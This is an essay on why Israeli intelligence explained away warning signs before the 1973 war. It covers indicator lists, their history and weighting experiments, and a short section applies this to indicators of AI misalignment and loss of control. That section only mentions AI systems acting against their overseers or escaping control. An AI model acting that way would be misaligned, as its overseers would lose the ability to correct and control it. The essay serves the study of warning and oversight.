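# How a strategic assumption overrides warning indicators, from the 1973 war to AI

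## What does it mean for an assumption to override a warning indicator?

On 5 October 1973, about a day before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, Israel's Directorate of Military Intelligence (AMAN) sent out a review of the two armies' activity on the borders. AMAN was then the only body in the country that produced intelligence estimates, so ministers and generals had no other estimate to compare with it. The review listed many preparations for an attack. In its fortieth paragraph, AMAN concluded that Egypt's emergency deployment along the Suez Canal looked like a sign of an offensive, but that as far as it could judge, Egypt had not changed its view of the balance of forces, so the probability that Egypt meant to resume fighting was low. The air-raid sirens went off at 2 p.m. the next day (*The fog of certainty*, Brookings, 2017). More than 2,600 Israeli soldiers died in the war.

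The weak step is the "therefore". An army is more likely to move up to the front if its leaders have come to think they can fight, so the deployment was itself evidence about Egypt's view of the balance. An assumption overrides a warning indicator when analysts use the assumption to interpret the indicator without counting the indicator as evidence against it, as AMAN did with its belief about Egypt and the deployment.

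A strategic assumption is a settled belief about what the other side will or can do, which analysts use to interpret new evidence. AMAN, Israel's military intelligence directorate, assumed that Egypt would not go to war without the air power to strike deep into Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis later called this assumption the Concept.

### The vocabulary of warning

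Strategic warning is notice that an enemy may attack, based on its preparations and intentions and given early enough to act on. Tactical warning comes when the attack has begun, or is so close that the forces are already moving or nobody can recall them. Cynthia Grabo, a warning analyst in the US Department of Defense for thirty years, makes this distinction in her monograph *Warning Intelligence* (1987). Her earlier textbook for fellow analysts, *A Handbook of Warning Intelligence* (1972), says that an intelligence service's job is strategic warning, and that a service that can warn only minutes before an attack has failed, whatever the warning is called.

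Official usage has never been that consistent. In the US Joint Chiefs of Staff dictionary that Grabo used, even a few minutes' notice counted as strategic warning. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, collected later American definitions and found that some define strategic warning by time (one puts it at six months to two years ahead), some by the breadth of the threat, and some by the rank of the person who receives it. They often describe a warning as a communication that has to come in time and persuade. Grabo had learned the importance of persuasion from a newcomer to the field. When he heard that indications analysts had correctly forecast both the North Korean attack of 1950 and China's entry into the war, he replied that they couldn't have done a very good job, "because no one believed you."

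The last warning Israel received in 1973 was close to the line between strategic and tactical warning. The head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, met an Egyptian source in London on the night of 5 October. The resulting telegram to the prime minister's military secretary, published by the Israel State Archives as *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*, warned that the Egyptian and Syrian armies would attack on 6 October, towards evening. The source put the chance of an attack at 99 percent, leaving one percent in case President Sadat changed his mind. The intelligence was good, but Israel's defence depended on calling up its reservists, and a few hours were not enough for that.

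An indicator is an action or behaviour that analysts name in advance as a sign of a feared development. Grabo defines it as a "known or theoretical step" that the enemy should or may take in preparing for hostilities. An indicator list is the written set of such steps for analysts and collectors to watch for. An indication is evidence that one of the steps has occurred. For example, "the enemy calls up reservists" is an indicator, and a report that reservists in a certain district received their papers on Tuesday is an indication. Grabo admits that many people in the field use the two words interchangeably, but the distinction is worth keeping because even an excellent list can fail when someone has to decide what a particular report means.

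That decision is seldom easy. Suppose, to take her own example, that an army issues new cards to its reservists. The cards may mean that a call-up is coming, or only that the army has changed its paperwork. A call-up may mean partial mobilisation or routine refresher training. Each step allows an innocent explanation, and an analyst who expects peace will find one without being dishonest or lazy.

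Indications do not become a warning simply by accumulating. Grabo calls warning a hypothesis that nobody can confirm or refute until it is too late. She allows exceptions, such as the last week of August 1939, when any newspaper reader could judge as well as a head of state that war was coming. But she found that few crises since then had been as clear.

A judgement made under those conditions can produce a false alarm, which is a warning with no attack, or a miss, which is an attack with no warning. A service can reduce its misses by warning at every troop movement, but then it faces the problem of the boy who cried wolf, which Proctor finds throughout the literature on warnings that come too early. False alarms are also hard to count, because if an enemy sees the defender preparing and calls off the attack, the record shows a warning and no attack. The Mossad's source suggested that Israel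 might get the attack called off by publishing news that proved it knew the plan. Had that worked, the telegram might well have been recorded as another false alarm. Grabo makes the general point that a service can rarely prove its forecast averted a disaster.

### Four ways in which warning fails

Between an enemy's preparations and a government's response, warning can break down at four points.

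An intelligence service may never collect a warning sign. At Pearl Harbor in 1941, the Americans did not make full use of reconnaissance aircraft that could have searched for the Japanese task force.

In other cases, someone collects the sign but it goes no further. In September 1973 an intern at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, concluded that war in the Middle East was imminent, and colleagues gradually came to agree. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's summary of the *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*, the agency could not pass this on as its own judgement because rules at the time barred it from producing "finished intelligence". Similarly, in spring 1950 two American groups that tracked indications were gravely concerned about what they saw, but Grabo thinks policymakers probably never saw their informal reports.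 Some of what the newcomer joked about as disbelief may simply have been a failure to deliver the warning.

People can also receive a warning sign and discount it because they find a reason why it does not mean what it seems to mean. The AMAN review is one example. The CIA (2012), in an essay on declassified papers about the war, endorses an early verdict that Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had not ignored the evidence but had misinterpreted it, as had the Israelis and the CIA itself. Explaining a report away takes more effort than ignoring it, because it means accepting that the report is true and then supplying an innocent cause for it.

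Finally, leaders may believe a warning and still not act, usually because they want to be surer first. *The fallacy of unambiguous warning*, a US Army War College article that uses Pearl Harbor and 1973 as its cases, treats this as a fault in military planning. Its author sat in on a meeting where officers tried to define "unambiguous warning" for a war plan. Each officer had a definition that all the others contested, and after more than ninety minutes they were angrier and no closer to agreeing. If a plan calls for action only after such a warning, the attack may come before anyone acts.

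An assumption overrides a warning indicator when the people who need the indicator receive it but explain it away. The assumption can also affect which information is collected and whether it is delivered. Grabo argues that where collection seems to have failed, the root cause was sometimes a poor assessment of the threat, which led people not to use the means they had. Her example is Pearl Harbor. Brookings describes how a service that holds one view of the enemy directs its collection towards evidence for that view. Delivery was a problem in 1973. On the afternoon of 5 October, 22 hours before the war, Israeli intelligence obtained what Gilboa, in *Crucial Warning Goes Unheeded*, calls a crucial warning of a very rare kind. Gilboa, who later headed AMAN's research division, says it went unheeded partly because of the analysts' "entrenched conception" and partly because the head of AMAN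 and the chief of staff were not in continuing conversation.

Grabo reports that most historians blame warning failures more on misperception and faulty analysis than on inadequate collection. The political scientist Richard Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (first published in 1978), also thinks that missing data was not the main problem, but he attributes major failures of attack warning primarily to the psychology of leaders and argues that no reorganisation of the intelligence services will prevent them. Both hold that the evidence was usually there, though hindsight probably exaggerates this. Grabo points out that an inquiry after the event can use far more information than analysts could at the time, when some of it was untranslated or had not yet reached the right people. This objection does not apply to the AMAN review, because AMAN already had the signs and recorded them in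 the review.

### Why analysts cannot do without assumptions

AMAN could not have dropped all its assumptions and let the evidence decide. *Keeping an Open Mind*, a chapter of Richards Heuer's book on the psychology of intelligence analysis, explains that analysts have to take up a question while hard information is still incomplete, so they fill the gaps with beliefs about how things normally go in the country concerned. The chapter calls a mind-set "neither good nor bad" but "unavoidable."

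Mind-sets also tend to be right. An article in the CIA's *Combating Mindset* says that a service pays its analysts to know, before they open the day's reports, which of two outcomes is more likely in their country. Most stable countries stay stable, and most leaders who have survived for a long time avoid disastrous initiatives. But the same mind-set distorts how analysts perceive new information, and they get little chance to learn this from experience. By Grabo's count, only a dozen or so crises in twenty years deserved study as warning problems, and an analyst might live through one or two in a career.

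Analysts also cannot simply discard assumptions because a correct warning needs one too. Tanks show what an enemy can do, but to work out what he intends, somebody has to judge his goals and how much risk he will accept. Grabo thinks this political judgement is often the main difference between people who see an attack coming and those who don't. In 1973 a better assumption would have served Israel better than none. As Brookings describes it, that assumption might have been that Sadat did not need to win on the battlefield, only to seize some ground and hold it for a few days, long enough for the superpowers to step in and force negotiations.

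So the useful question is when an assumption stops being open to evidence. Israel had an example of one that stayed open. Before the war of 1967 Aharon Yariv, the general in charge of military intelligence, believed that Egypt was too entangled in Yemen's civil war to attack Israel, and that its build-up was meant only to deter. Days before the war he changed his assessment on the strength of how Egypt had deployed its air force. Brookings credits an alternative explanation that he had kept in reserve, along with a habit of doubt. (Israel then struck first, so the war never tested whether his new reading of Egypt was right.)

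An assumption overrides warning indicators when no number of them could have changed the conclusion. Brookings describes assumptions so deeply embedded in an organisation that its members treat them as fact, and notes that people who meet contradictory information look by default for an explanation that leaves their assessment unchanged. Each of these explanations can be sensible on its own. An analyst may have good reason to discount a sign because war was very unlikely to begin with, or because the same sign appears before every exercise.

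The Concept came close to being irrefutable, even though AMAN had said it would change its view if Egypt acquired advanced strike aircraft or missiles. The analysts were waiting for that evidence, so they did not treat the troops and guns massing along the canal as a reason to doubt the Concept.

### Why the question now arises for AI

Developers and research institutes have begun to name in advance the behaviours that would signal danger from AI systems. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) proposes seven indicators, using a method taken directly from the intelligence services, including the distinction between indicators and indications. The people who read the indications will have settled beliefs about what these systems can or would do, and could explain the indications away as AMAN did.

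Such indicators warn of misalignment or loss of control. Misalignment is an AI system's tendency to act against the intentions of those responsible for it. Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer prevent, limit or reverse what an AI system does. Misalignment can lead to loss of control, but either can occur alone. Operators may catch a misaligned system and switch it off. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite the possibility that armies and companies come to depend so heavily on automation that nobody has meaningful control any more, even if no system is misaligned. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, if the disruption is great enough.

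Definitions of loss of control differ in how serious an incident must be to count. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the definition in the 2026 AI Safety Report because it excludes lesser incidents. Under that definition, systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". The term loss of control now appears in California's Senate Bill 53, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and some developers' safety policies, but Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, finds that policymakers still have no shared, actionable understanding of what it means.

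## How do analysts build and read a list of indicators?

The method that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrowed for AI goes back to 1948, when a communist coup in Prague led British and American analysts to look for signs that the Red Army would seize Berlin. Sayle (2025) recounts in *The Origins of Indications Intelligence* how the British drew up a "check list" for judging Soviet intentions in East Germany and passed it to the Americans, who produced a much longer one with 112 indicators. London's Joint Intelligence Committee cut the American list to 81 and approved it as "Indications of Russian Preparedness for War".

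In late 1949 the American agencies were each asked to name two "Check List officers" to read the lists, who would meet informally and compare what they had seen. The director of central intelligence soon objected to the name "Check List Group" because it suggested that the members only collected and filed reports. The State Department wanted a committee that would compare reports and judge them jointly. Officials were still negotiating its charter when North Korea invaded the South in June 1950. By January 1951 the United States had a permanent Watch Committee, which failed to foresee the October war in 1973. The committee gained a full-time staff, the National Indications Center, in 1954.

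Some State Department officials worried from the start that a list would make the work mechanical. The US Air Defense Command in Colorado Springs had the most mechanical system. Its intelligence staff kept a wall board with a place for every indicator. They added a plug for each report they judged to be an indication, and with enough plugs an indicator changed colour from yellow to red to black. Every report counted equally. G. G. Crean, who chaired Canada's Joint Intelligence Committee, visited in March 1954 and was not persuaded. A plug could represent a new airfield but not a political situation, and the plugs accumulated without anyone reconsidering the old ones. Crean reported that the entire board might turn black without war following, because it could not reflect Soviet intentions.

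### Patton's rules

By 1959 the National Indications Center had a staff of 25 and had begun to develop a doctrine. Patton, in *The Monitoring of War Indicators*, defined an indicator as a major action that the Soviets "must take" before they are ready for war. Grabo's definition is looser and also includes steps that an enemy may take. The difference affects what an analyst can infer from not seeing a step. If the enemy must take the step and the analyst would have seen it, its absence suggests that the enemy is not ready for war, but the absence of an optional step is much weaker evidence.

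To choose indicators, Patton and his colleagues asked five questions:

- Which steps are essential if the Soviets and their allies are preparing for a major war soon?
- Which steps commit the country so deeply that they would come only, or most probably, after a decision to fight?
- Given what the services can realistically collect, what would they accept as evidence that a step is under way?
- In a crisis, how can analysts tell precautions from preparations for a deliberate attack?
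- What would show that Soviet leaders were considering the question of war at all?

They then sorted the indicators into four stages. Long-range indicators were efforts to build up particular military capabilities. Medium-range indicators might follow a decision to make the country or its forces ready for any eventuality, before anyone had issued operational plans. Short-range indicators appeared as the Soviets alerted or positioned forces for a specific attack, or to meet an American one. Immediate indicators came just before the attack or during it. The stages were meant to range from actions that did not commit the Soviets to war to actions so urgent and costly that they seemed to.

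Besides the general list, Patton planned detailed lists for subjects such as civil defence and military medicine, and others for particular observers. Embassy staff in Moscow, for example, might notice that some underground stations had closed and that fire engines were missing from their usual places, which could confirm a suspicion that late civil defence preparations had begun. Another list was planned for people looking out of train windows. Patton admitted that nothing really satisfactory had been found for missiles, the weapon that gave the least notice.

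Analysts were to look for patterns among the indicators. When one major indicator appeared alone, the center told its collectors which others should accompany it, so that they could look for them. This is probably the best use of a list, because it turns a suspicion into a testable prediction. Warnings to the government would come in stages as a pattern developed. An early warning might express only unease, a later one might name the further steps that would make war look imminent, and an unconditional warning would come when analysts were convinced.

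Patton also wanted indications officers to work from certain assumptions, though anyone could legitimately challenge them in a particular case. Officers should assume that the Soviets were waiting for a good moment to attack, that the attack would aim for maximum surprise and might come in a period of calm, and that Moscow might decide on war without the military capability Americans would think it needed. Under its Concept, AMAN assumed the opposite about Egypt in 1973, that Egypt would not go to war without air power it did not have.

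Patton therefore told analysts always to consider a military exercise as a deployment and a change in readiness, or as a rehearsal for an attack. An exercise is the most convenient innocent explanation for troops on the move. But the rule can produce false alarms. Euan Davis, who described the warning analyst's job about a decade later in *A Watchman for All Seasons*, cited the North Korean army's activity near the border before June 1950, where every earlier episode had turned out to be preparation for manoeuvres. An analyst who followed Patton's rule would have treated each one as a possible attack and been wrong every time until the last. Patton knew the danger of crying wolf but thought that joint discussion in the Watch Committee would filter out the alarmists, and he reported that false scares had become fewer.

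Patton expected less from indicators in local crises. An army preparing a limited attack may finish its build-up and then wait for a political decision. Indicators can show that the army is ready and may narrow the search for evidence of that decision, but he did not think they could do much more.

### An experiment with weights

The Colorado Springs board gave every report the same weight, which was plainly wrong, but nobody had established the right weights. Patton had heard proposals for a machine that would store coded and weighted reports and give a "temperature" reading, along with the area and time of danger. He hesitated because the reports would often be uncertain and the weights even more so. In *A Study in Indications Methodology* (1963), Ramsey and Boerner tried to find out whether experienced people could assign such weights and agree on them.

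They began with the National Indications Center's revised list of 123 indicators and set up seven hypotheses about what the Soviet bloc might be doing: premeditated surprise attack, pre-emptive attack, escalation from limited to general war, limited war, guerrilla warfare, a diplomatic crisis with no military intent, and military suppression of internal conflicts. They weren't sure the approach would yield anything, so they took a sample of 28 indicators: six of the 28 on intercontinental strike forces, thirteen of the 62 on general military activity, and nine of the 33 on civilian life. The sample included the forward deployment of long-range bombers, restrictions on leave, heavier censorship and the recall of Soviet scientists from visits abroad.

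Five people who knew the warning problem worked through the sample independently. Each made 196 judgements, giving every indicator a weight for every hypothesis. A weight of +2 meant that the indicator strongly supported the hypothesis, +1 that it gave some support, 0 that it made no difference, −1 that it counted against the hypothesis, and −2 that it counted against it more strongly.

The judges agreed closely on many indicators, though some tended to avoid the extreme weights. On others they hardly agreed. When Ramsey and Boerner asked for reasons, some of the disagreements proved irreconcilable, but others arose because the judges had understood the hypotheses differently. Once the hypotheses were clarified, the judges assigned new weights and much of the discrepancy went away. Ramsey and Boerner concluded that they needed to define a hypothesis by at least seven components: the element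 of surprise, the area attacked, the attacker, the forces, the weapons, the targets, and any diplomatic or economic measures. These components could be combined into several hundred thousand hypotheses, but Ramsey and Boerner thought fewer than fifty were plausible.

To show how weights can separate hypotheses, they gave a small invented example with three indicators and three hypotheses. The numbers are average weights.

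| | Hypothesis 1 | Hypothesis 2 | Hypothesis 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator 1 | −1.5 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| Indicator 2 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| Indicator 3 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Indicator 3 has the largest positive weights in the table, but it doesn't help an analyst choose between hypotheses 2 and 3. Adding up the weights shows this, although Ramsey and Boerner did not do so themselves. If an analyst has seen indicators 1 and 2, hypothesis 2 scores −0.5 and hypothesis 3 scores 0.5. If indicator 3 then appears, both scores rise by 1.5, to 1.0 and 2.0, and the gap between them remains 1.0.

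Suppose that hypothesis 2 is a large exercise and hypothesis 3 is an attack. Troops moving to the border (indicator 3) would support both about equally. An analyst who saw them would have good reason to think that something was going on, but no more reason than before to think it was an attack rather than an exercise. Indicator 3 lacks diagnosticity here, which is how well a piece of evidence separates one hypothesis from its rivals. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number. Diagnosticity depends on which hypotheses the analyst is comparing. Indicator 3 is very useful against hypothesis 1, since it favours each of the other two by 2.0 points.

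For the full analysis Ramsey and Boerner cut the sample to eight indicators:

1. a major deployment of tankers and long-range bombers to forward bases
2. expanded submarine barrier operations
3. the widespread appearance of new cryptographic or transmission systems
4. tighter military security, such as new travel restrictions
5. a major stand-down of the Tactical Air Force for maintenance
6. consultation by satellite leaders with Moscow and Peking
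7. a sudden shift to softer propaganda, especially in a crisis
8. the cancellation of scheduled visits by Soviet scientists outside the bloc, or their recall

For each hypothesis, they averaged the five judges' weights and drew a profile of the eight averages. Limited war and guerrilla warfare had the most similar profiles. The profile for a diplomatic crisis somewhat resembled the one for the suppression of internal conflicts. Surprise attack, pre-emptive attack and escalation each had a distinct profile.

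A space with eight dimensions, one for each indicator, can't be drawn, so Ramsey and Boerner used an IBM 709 computer to replace the indicators with eight new scales, each a weighted sum of all the original ones. Two of the scales, Z6 and Z2, held 52 and 24 percent of the information in the profiles, so a flat chart of those two preserved about three quarters of it. Z6 separated general war from smaller conflicts. Submarine operations, new codes and softer propaganda moved a hypothesis towards the general-war end, and consultation among bloc leaders moved it the other way. Ramsey and Boerner thought softer propaganda could be a sign of a coming war because it might be an attempt to lull the United States into lowering its guard.

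The vertical scale, Z2, caused trouble. The computer placed each hypothesis on it by multiplying each of the hypothesis's eight average weights by a fixed number and adding the results. The multipliers were 1.58 for the forward deployment of bombers, −1.29 for the stand-down of the Tactical Air Force and 1.04 for consultation among bloc leaders. The other five were between −0.67 and 0.68. Limited war, guerrilla warfare and internal suppression all scored low. Ramsey and Boerner attributed the low scores to the stand-down, reasoning that a limited war would probably use tactical aircraft.

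A reader, Anthony Quibble, checked this against the profiles and pointed out in a published letter, in *Study in Indications Methodology*, that the judges had counted a stand-down as evidence against all three hypotheses, and most strongly against limited war. Their weights for it were therefore negative, and multiplying them by −1.29 gives positive numbers, so the stand-down should have pushed the three hypotheses up the scale. Quibble suspected that people had different moments in mind. An air force is less able to fight while it is grounded for maintenance, but readier afterwards.

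Ramsey and Boerner conceded the point in their answer and reported that two more of their explanations contradicted the judges' weights. They maintained that the main result stood, because the patterns of weights still distinguished the hypotheses however anyone explained them. That seems right, but the exchange shows how easily an expert can supply a sensible military reason for a result, even when the judgements that produced the result contradict that reason.

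Although the experiment succeeded, it measured only whether five experts' opinions formed distinct patterns. It did not compare their weights with what had preceded real attacks, so the weights could have been consistent and wrong. The seven hypotheses also did not include the possibility that the Soviets were holding an exercise, or that nothing unusual was happening. The weights might therefore help an analyst tell one kind of trouble from another, but they could not help much with the choice AMAN faced in 1973, between an attack and no attack.

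Ramsey and Boerner wanted to repeat the work with all 123 indicators, but conditions did not favour such research. Marchio finds in *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* that between 1947 and 1970 American attention and resources went overwhelmingly to gaps in collection, such as those the U-2 spy plane was built to fill, while most efforts to improve analysis were limited and intermittent.

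### What happened to the lists in use

Grabo, who worked at the National Indications Center, described in her 1972 handbook how well the lists had worked. Compilers draw on three sources. The first is logic and long precedent, which show that any country must supply its forces, alert or move them, and give the order to attack. The second is knowledge of a particular army's doctrine, which makes the items specific, so that "mobilization of manpower" becomes a dozen separate steps. The third is what the country did in a recent war or crisis, which Grabo valued highly because no amount of theory replaces it. Compilers learn most from a crisis that ends in fighting, because if it ends without war, nobody can be sure which of the observed measures were real preparations for war.

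The best recent example was the Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia on 20–21 August 1968, from which American analysts learned more about Soviet mobilisation and supply than from anything else since the Second World War. It also helped to discredit the time stages. Some of the Soviet units that invaded in August had mobilised and moved to the border on 7–8 May, then stood ready for more than three months. According to a defector, one regiment gave its troops their basic load of ammunition on 9 May and later took it back. Issuing ammunition looks like one of the last steps before an attack, so an analyst who relied on the stages would have expected an invasion in May and might have stopped worrying by July.

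Preparations can also go much faster than the stages allow. Before the Soviet army suppressed the Hungarian revolt of 1956, it went through all the stages in a few days. News of a step may also arrive days or weeks late, so a development that looks new may already be old. By 1972 most lists had dropped the distinction between long-term and short-term preparations, and analysts had to judge timing case by case. Most lists had also dropped some items so long-term that they hardly counted as indicators, such as the start of a large submarine-building programme.

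Grabo recommended a chronology, which lists every possible indication by the date it happened rather than the date it was reported. It should include the actions of one's own side, since an enemy's alert may be a response to them. But during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American indications analysts could not get information about US deployments to Florida that thousands of servicemen and their families already had.

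Analysts should not expect a list to fill up. Even a crisis with a great national mobilisation may involve only a small fraction of the actions on a comprehensive list, and the best collection system will observe only some of those. The steps just before an attack are among the most important and the least likely to be detected in time. Grabo nevertheless kept hard-to-detect items on the list, because a collector might get lucky. Every crisis also produces actions that nobody had thought to include. An attack may therefore be imminent even when many items on the list have not been observed, so any rule based on counting items is dangerous.

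Grabo wrote that people seldom used their lists. A military attaché abroad, if he had received one at all, tended to regard it as one more document to keep in the safe. He had no way to check many of its items, and the rest were too general to help someone who already knew what was abnormal in his area. Analysts at headquarters seldom looked at the list either, and those who had helped to write it hardly needed to. Ticking off items, she wrote, "has never produced warning--and it never will." She thought that writing the list might be the most useful part, because it forced people to work out in detail how an enemy would go to war. In a real crisis, an analyst could also use the list to separate the steps that had definitely not occurred from those that were simply unknown, and so decide what to ask collectors about.

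An analyst has to know what an item means before ticking it. When the first reports came in from Cuba that some Soviet units were at "combat readiness number one", the Americans responsible for warning judgements could not find out through their usual channels whether this was the highest or the lowest state of readiness. The meaning of an item can also change over time. Davis noted that before the Arab-Israeli war of 1967 the Soviet navy had no year-round surface squadron in the Mediterranean. It soon had one, which gradually grew. Soviet heavy bombers likewise flew off Iceland and North America in numbers that would have alarmed analysts a few years earlier. Each change made the next one look more normal. An enemy who increases activity slowly enough can prepare for war without ever departing far from the recent average.

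Grabo did not think computers could remove the need for these judgements. Someone would have to choose which reports to enter, and that choice could determine the result in advance. She also suspected that a machine would be easier to deceive than an alert analyst, since a good deception supplies plenty of plausible evidence for the wrong conclusion.

### Where the list stops

Several weeks before the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, American warning analysts reported that the Soviets were militarily prepared to intervene if the Kremlin considered it necessary. Davis offers this as a satisfactory example of what strategic intelligence can provide. The report left open whether the Kremlin would consider it necessary. Some in the intelligence agencies argued strongly that the Soviets probably would not invade, because the world's condemnation would deter them. An analyst could accept every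 report of troops at the border and still hold that view.

The analyst needed a way to decide how far the troops should weaken the belief. That depends partly on the prior, the probability that an analyst gives a hypothesis before counting the new evidence. Ramsey and Boerner's weights indicate which way an indicator should move an analyst's opinion, and roughly how strongly, but they don't supply the prior. Ramsey and Boerner acknowledged that they had left the strategic setting to the judges' imagination and had not tried to account for how probable each indicator was. Some of the judges' own prior beliefs may therefore have influenced the weights without anyone noticing.

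Webb (1969), in a review of what distorts the reading of indicators, explained that people match data to hypotheses they have already learned. An indicator list does not prevent this. Two analysts can tick the same items and reach different conclusions, without either misreading a report, if one began nearly certain of peace and the other thought war as likely as not. The list does not show whose starting point is better, or how many more indications it should take to change the mind of the analyst who expects peace.

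## What did Israeli intelligence see before 6 October 1973, and how did it explain it?

In the autumn of 1973, the heads of AMAN were nearly certain there would be no war, and much of that certainty came from an excellent spy. His information was true when he gave it, but by the day of the attack it had been out of date for about a year.

The Agranat Commission (1974), the state inquiry into the war, gave a more specific version of the Concept's first clause, which was that Egypt would not go to war until it could paralyse the Israeli air force by attacking Israel's main airfields. The second clause was that Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt.

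### Where the Concept came from

The spy was Ashraf Marwan, whom the head of the Mossad met in London the night before the war. He had volunteered in 1969, when his father-in-law, Gamal Abdel Nasser, was president of Egypt, and he later became a confidant of Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat. According to *Enigma*, Bruce Riedel's Brookings history of the failure, Marwan handed over scores of documents, including the Egyptian forces' complete order of battle and detailed plans for an attack across the canal.

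Marwan also reported that Sadat was waiting for Arab partners, Soviet long-range fighter-bombers that could hit Israeli aircraft on the ground, and Soviet Scud missiles that could reach Tel Aviv and so make Israel hesitate to bomb Cairo. The Israelis went further than Marwan's reports and reasoned that any Arab offensive was bound to fail, so the Arabs would not go to war for years.

During 1972 Sadat stopped waiting and settled on a smaller war. His army would cross the canal, take a strip about ten kilometres deep and try to hold it. Anti-aircraft missiles on the Egyptian side could protect troops who stayed close to the canal, so he did not need to destroy Israel's airfields, and Egypt's lack of bombers no longer mattered much.

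Marwan also told the Mossad, after April 1973, that Sadat now thought the missiles gave enough cover for a crossing. How widely this report was shared is disputed. The Forward's *In the Trenches Panic and Disillusionment* cites the historian Uri Bar-Joseph, who holds that Major General Eli Zeira, the head of AMAN, did not pass it on.

In August 1973 the Soviets gave Egypt one of the weapons on Sadat's old list, a Scud brigade with several dozen missiles, and training began near Alexandria. But Marwan said on the eve of the war that Egypt's new medium-range missiles were not yet operational and would play no part in the attack. So even in October someone who held strictly to the Concept could have said that Egypt was still not ready. The Concept was right about what Egypt needed for the war Sadat had earlier planned, but he no longer planned to fight that war.

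### Why the army depended on a warning

About 80 percent of Israel's army were reservists. The army needed at least two days to call them up and get them to the fronts, and in 1972 AMAN had promised in writing that five or six days' warning was much more likely. The Agranat Commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise. Because the army relied on that promise, nobody had worked out a detailed plan for the regular forces to hold off Egypt and Syria on their own.

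Without its reserves, Israel had very few troops and tanks at the front. According to Brookings, Syria attacked the Golan Heights with 1,400 tanks against Israel's 177. Along the canal, 450 Israeli soldiers in 16 small forts faced five Egyptian infantry divisions, with one Israeli armoured division behind the forts.

Zeira later disputed what he had promised. In letters to the commission, quoted in *Declassified* (Gross, 2020), he says that at a meeting on 18 April 1973 he assured Golda Meir, the prime minister, of a warning about preparations for war but never about intentions. The distinction is fair, since troops are easier to observe than a president's intentions, but it does little to excuse AMAN, which did see the preparations in October.

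### The signs and their explanations

Each of the main signs came with an explanation that left the Concept intact, until the last one.

| Date | What Israel saw or heard | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| November–December 1972 | Mossad sources report that Sadat has ordered his army to open fire at the end of December | War would be illogical for Egypt |
| April–May 1973 | Marwan warns of war in mid-May; Egyptian artillery and bridging equipment move forward | An exercise; Egypt is not ready to cross the canal |
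| 25 September | King Hussein of Jordan reports that Syrian units are in attack positions and that Egypt would probably cooperate | Too vague, probably guesswork; at worst a limited Syrian reprisal |
| Late September to 3 October | Syria has 850 tanks and 31 anti-aircraft missile batteries forward, near the Golan | Syria fears an Israeli attack after losing a dozen aircraft on 13 September |
| 1–7 October | Egypt calls up reserves, cancels leave and moves guns, tanks and ammunition to the canal | An exercise, like earlier ones |
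| 4–5 October | Soviet aircraft collect families from Egypt and Syria; Soviet ships leave Alexandria | The Soviets fear an Israeli attack, or have fallen out with their allies |
| Night of 5–6 October | Marwan says that both countries will attack on 6 October | None |

### Two alarms without a war

AMAN's judgment could look reasonable during the first alarm. On 1 December 1972 Meir met her ministers and the heads of the services to discuss reports that Egypt would soon open fire. According to the Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, Zeira put the chance of an attempt to cross the canal at "close to zero". Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, doubted that estimate but also expected only local fighting. Two days later several ministers warned against relying too much on logic, and Meir said of war, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might."

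Over the next few weeks Israel learned that Sadat had dropped his plan for the time being. AMAN had been right that nothing would happen, but Sadat seems to have had a plan and then changed his mind, which is much more worrying than if he had never had one.

In April 1973 Marwan sent his Mossad handler the code word for imminent war. Zamir flew to London, where Marwan told him that the attack would come in mid-May and that Algerian and Libyan aircraft were moving to Egypt to support it. Zeira and Brigadier General Aryeh Shalev, who ran AMAN's research, told the cabinet that the probability of war was very low. The army still called up some reserves and moved a few units forward, but no war came in May.

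After the spring, AMAN had more authority, and Marwan had been wrong about a date. On 3 October Shalev reminded Meir that AMAN had been right in May. But according to Brookings, Egypt had left many artillery units forward when the exercise ended, along with bridging equipment for the canal and anti-aircraft missiles that covered part of Sinai. By autumn the Israelis were used to seeing this equipment across the canal, and Egypt had less left to move. Davis had described the same problem with Soviet ships and bombers.

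### King Hussein and the Syrian front

On the evening of 25 September King Hussein flew secretly to a Mossad guesthouse north of Tel Aviv to see Meir. Jordan was formally at war with Israel, but he had been meeting its leaders for years, and two weeks earlier he had met Sadat and President Assad of Syria in Cairo. The Israeli news site Ynet quotes him as saying that a very sensitive source in Syria had reported all the relevant units in position over the past two days, under cover of exercises. He said he knew from earlier information that these were "pre-jump positions", but that nobody could be sure what this meant. When Meir asked whether Syria might act without Egypt, he said he didn't think so and believed the two would cooperate.

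Hussein gave no date, and he probably couldn't have. According to Brookings, there is good reason to think that Egypt and Syria had not yet fully settled on one. His was an ordinary strategic warning from someone with exceptional access, and it came eleven days before the attack, more than enough time to call up the reserves.

Lieutenant Colonel Zusia Keniezer, who headed AMAN's Jordan desk, was listening from another room. He told Shalev that the bottom line was war with both Egypt and Syria, and Shalev called him an alarmist. The next day Moshe Dayan, the defence minister, discussed the warning with Zeira and Shalev, who thought it too vague and probably guesswork. Dayan agreed with them, but he went to see the Golan for himself and ordered some reinforcements. Meir left for Strasbourg and did not return until 2 or 3 October. (Accounts differ.)

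Ynet reports that the later discussions left out the link Hussein had made between the Syrian preparations and Egypt. This was a serious loss because the Concept's second clause held that Syria would not fight without Egypt. AMAN also believed that Egypt would not fight, so it concluded that the Syrian build-up must be harmless. But an analyst who saw that Syria was plainly getting ready to fight could have used the same clause to infer that Egypt was probably getting ready too. The clause was correct, since Syria attacked together with Egypt.

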